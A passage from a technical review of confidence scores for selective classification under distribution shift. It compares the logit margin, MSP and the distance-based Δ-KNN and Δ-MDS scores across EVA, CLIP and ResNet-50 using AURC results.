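They propose this margin and a geometric version of it, which first divides each logit by the length of that label's weight vector in the last layer. This turns the logits into distances from the labels' boundaries. In an artificial example with four classes in a plane, the geometric margin rejects points near the boundaries between classes, whereas MSP mostly rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet. Small perturbations push points across the nearest boundary, so most of the errors are still close to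 it and the margin rejects them. The advantage disappears at high coverage when the perturbations are large enough to mix the classes thoroughly.

Liang and colleagues expect an input from a new class to have no clearly largest logit. The aeroplane from the introduction is a counterexample because its margin is 4, the same as the sharp cat's. Like MSP, the margin cannot detect an outlier that resembles one class much more than the others.

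Their main test used EVA, a large pretrained image classifier. The table gives the AURC in percent for ImageNet alone and for ImageNet with corrupted images, images from new classes, or both added.

| Score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | With new classes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 4.78 | 11.6 | 5.43 |
| MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
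| SIRC | 3.36 | 5.83 | 13.7 | 6.52 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

The margins have the lowest AURC in every column except the one with new classes, where nearest-neighbour distance does better. The last column barely reflects performance on new classes, because they make up less than 2% of the test if all the images are pooled. There are only 17,256 images from new classes, compared with 50,000 corrupted images for each of 19 corruption types.

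The differences are larger at low coverage. When the test set includes new classes and risk is averaged over coverage levels up to 10%, the risk is 1.0% for the margin and 13.1% for MSP. MSP therefore gave some of its highest confidence scores to wrong answers.

These gains did not appear on two datasets with naturally occurring shifts, one of wild animal photographs from cameras in new places and the other of Amazon reviews by new users. With ID and shifted inputs combined, the AURC on the photographs was 10.0% for the margin, 10.1% for MSP and a far worse 34.4% for energy. On the reviews, it was 14.2% for the margin and 14.0% for MSP. Liang and colleagues conclude that existing OOD scores do not perform well when the aim is to avoid wrong labels.

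### Ranking by the odds of a correct label

Heng and Soh have the same aim but derive their scores from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. Instead of comparing ID inputs with outliers, they apply it to the hypotheses that the classifier's label is right and that it is wrong. The optimal score is then

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c is the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and p_w is the density of those it mislabels. Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. ID inputs, noisy dogs and foxes can all contribute to p_w, so the rule needs no separate term for outliers.

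By Bayes' rule, the odds that a label is right are s(x) · a / (1 − a), where a is the classifier's accuracy on the test stream. Suppose a is 80%, and sketches make up 10% of the correctly labelled inputs and 40% of the mislabelled ones. Then s(x) for a sketch is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and the odds are 0.25 · (0.8 / 0.2) = 1, so half the sketches get the right label. Ranking inputs by s(x) is the same as ranking them by the probability that their labels are right, so it is equivalent to Chow's rule for the test stream. Using the ratio also provides a way to estimate that ranking from distances.

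Heng and Soh run the classifier on its labelled training data and separate the examples it gets right from those it gets wrong. They then compute two scores:

- Δ-MDS fits class means and a shared covariance to each group and compares the Mahalanobis distances of the input to the two groups.
- Δ-KNN is log(v) − log(u), where u is the distance to the k-th nearest correctly classified example and v is the distance to the k-th nearest misclassified one. In practice, it averages the logarithms over the k nearest examples.

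Both scores are high when an input is closer to correctly classified examples than to misclassified ones. Suppose an image of an animal is 0.80 from the correct examples and 0.40 from the misclassified ones, while an image of an aeroplane is 1.20 and 1.25 from them. Their Δ-KNN scores are −0.69 and 0.04, so the system rejects the animal first, whereas ordinary nearest-neighbour distance would reject the aeroplane first. Δ-KNN depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so an input far from both groups gets a neutral score instead of a low one.

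The researchers prove that Δ-MDS is optimal if the features in each group are normally distributed, and that Δ-KNN is optimal in the limit of unlimited examples. Both proofs require p_c and p_w for the test stream, but the scores use estimates from training data. Under covariate shift, these estimates can differ from the test stream's p_c and p_w, so the evidence for the scores in that setting is experimental.

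The table gives the AURC in percent for a version of CLIP. Each shifted set is mixed with ordinary ImageNet images, and the last column is the average over ImageNet and six shifted sets. The ImageNet-R task is easier because it has fewer classes.

| Score | ImageNet | Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches | Corrupted images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 9.08 | 2.00 | 12.3 | 15.1 | 8.43 |
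| SIRC, L1 norm | 16.3 | 3.90 | 20.7 | 22.1 | 14.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 10.5 | 2.51 | 14.1 | 16.7 | 9.83 |
| Δ-KNN | 4.60 | 1.42 | 7.55 | 12.1 | 5.89 |
| Logit margin | 4.83 | 0.81 | 6.84 | 12.6 | 5.67 |
| Δ-KNN plus margin | 3.98 | 0.77 | 6.13 | 11.3 | 5.01 |

Separating correct from misclassified examples lowers the average for nearest-neighbour distance by 40%. But most of the improvement over MSP comes from the margin alone. Adding Δ-KNN to the margin lowers the average by only another 0.66 points. Some of the margin's lead over MSP may come from the scale of CLIP's logits, since MSP would approach the same ranking if the logits were large enough.

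Heng and Soh also tested four sets of images from new classes. With EVA, Δ-MDS had an average AURC of 5.70%, compared with 6.60% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, 6.80% for the margin and 8.20% for MSP. Distances are thus more useful for new classes than for changed appearance, as Liang and colleagues also found. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known classes in two of the four sets, Places and ImageNet-O.

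The gains were small for text. On Amazon reviews that included new users, a small language model had an AURC of 13.9% with MSP, 14.1% with the margin and 13.6% with Δ-MDS plus MSP.

### Models trained on web collections

Defining ID inputs by the labelled training data suits a classifier trained only on those data, but CLIP was trained on images from across the web. A sketch of a dog is OOD relative to ImageNet's photographs, but CLIP's training images may include many sketches of dogs.

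In Heng and Soh's results, MSP has a similar AURC on ImageNet alone with CLIP (9.08%) and with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet (9.67%). When sketches are added to the test set, the AURC rises to 12.3% with CLIP and 23.4% with the ResNet-50. This suggests that a detector that rejected every sketch would discard many more correct answers with CLIP than with the ResNet-50.

How useful distance scores are also depends on the model. The next table compares scores on a mixture of ImageNet and corrupted images using a normalised AURC, which is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one.

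| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.203 | 0.215 | 0.328 |
| Logit margin | 0.193 | 0.163 | 0.226 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.900 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.23 | 0.236 | 0.426 |
| Δ-MDS plus margin | 0.180 | 0.143 | 0.170 |

With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance does worse than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, possibly because of the problem Müller and Hein found with short feature vectors. The distance is informative with EVA and CLIP. The three models differ in size and design as well as pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

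Heng and Soh included ResNet-50 to check that their gains did not depend on large-scale pretraining. With ResNet-50, Δ-MDS plus the margin has the lowest average AURC, but at 15.8% it is only slightly better than the margin alone (16.2%) and MSP (16.5%). MSP is best on the sketches, although they say that their methods outperform all baselines.

With CLIP, the engineer also influences what counts as normal by choosing the text that describes each class. Heng and Soh used "a real, high-quality, clear and clean photo of a" followed by the class name, which improved the scores slightly over the default wording. They suggest that this wording makes CLIP less confident about sketches and corrupted images, on which it makes more errors.

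They also argue that new classes matter less for such models, because the list of labels is large and easy to change. An engineer who expects foxes can add "fox" to the list. As with negative labels, this works only for outliers that someone has anticipated. In some tasks, the list also can't be changed. The medical classifiers in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* have a fixed set of diagnoses, so a patient with another disease is still an outlier, no matter how many scans the model was trained on.

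Broad pretraining also does not ensure that confidence falls when an input becomes uninformative. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) requires that raising a vision-language model's confidence threshold steadily reduce errors on familiar inputs, and that the model lose confidence when it has too little evidence. The paper describes a system that appears to abstain appropriately on familiar inputs but stays too confident when the evidence is degraded. A question about a degraded video still has a correct answer, but the video may no longer contain enough information to find it. Both policies call for abstaining in that case, but an overconfident model would pass the confidence threshold and answer.
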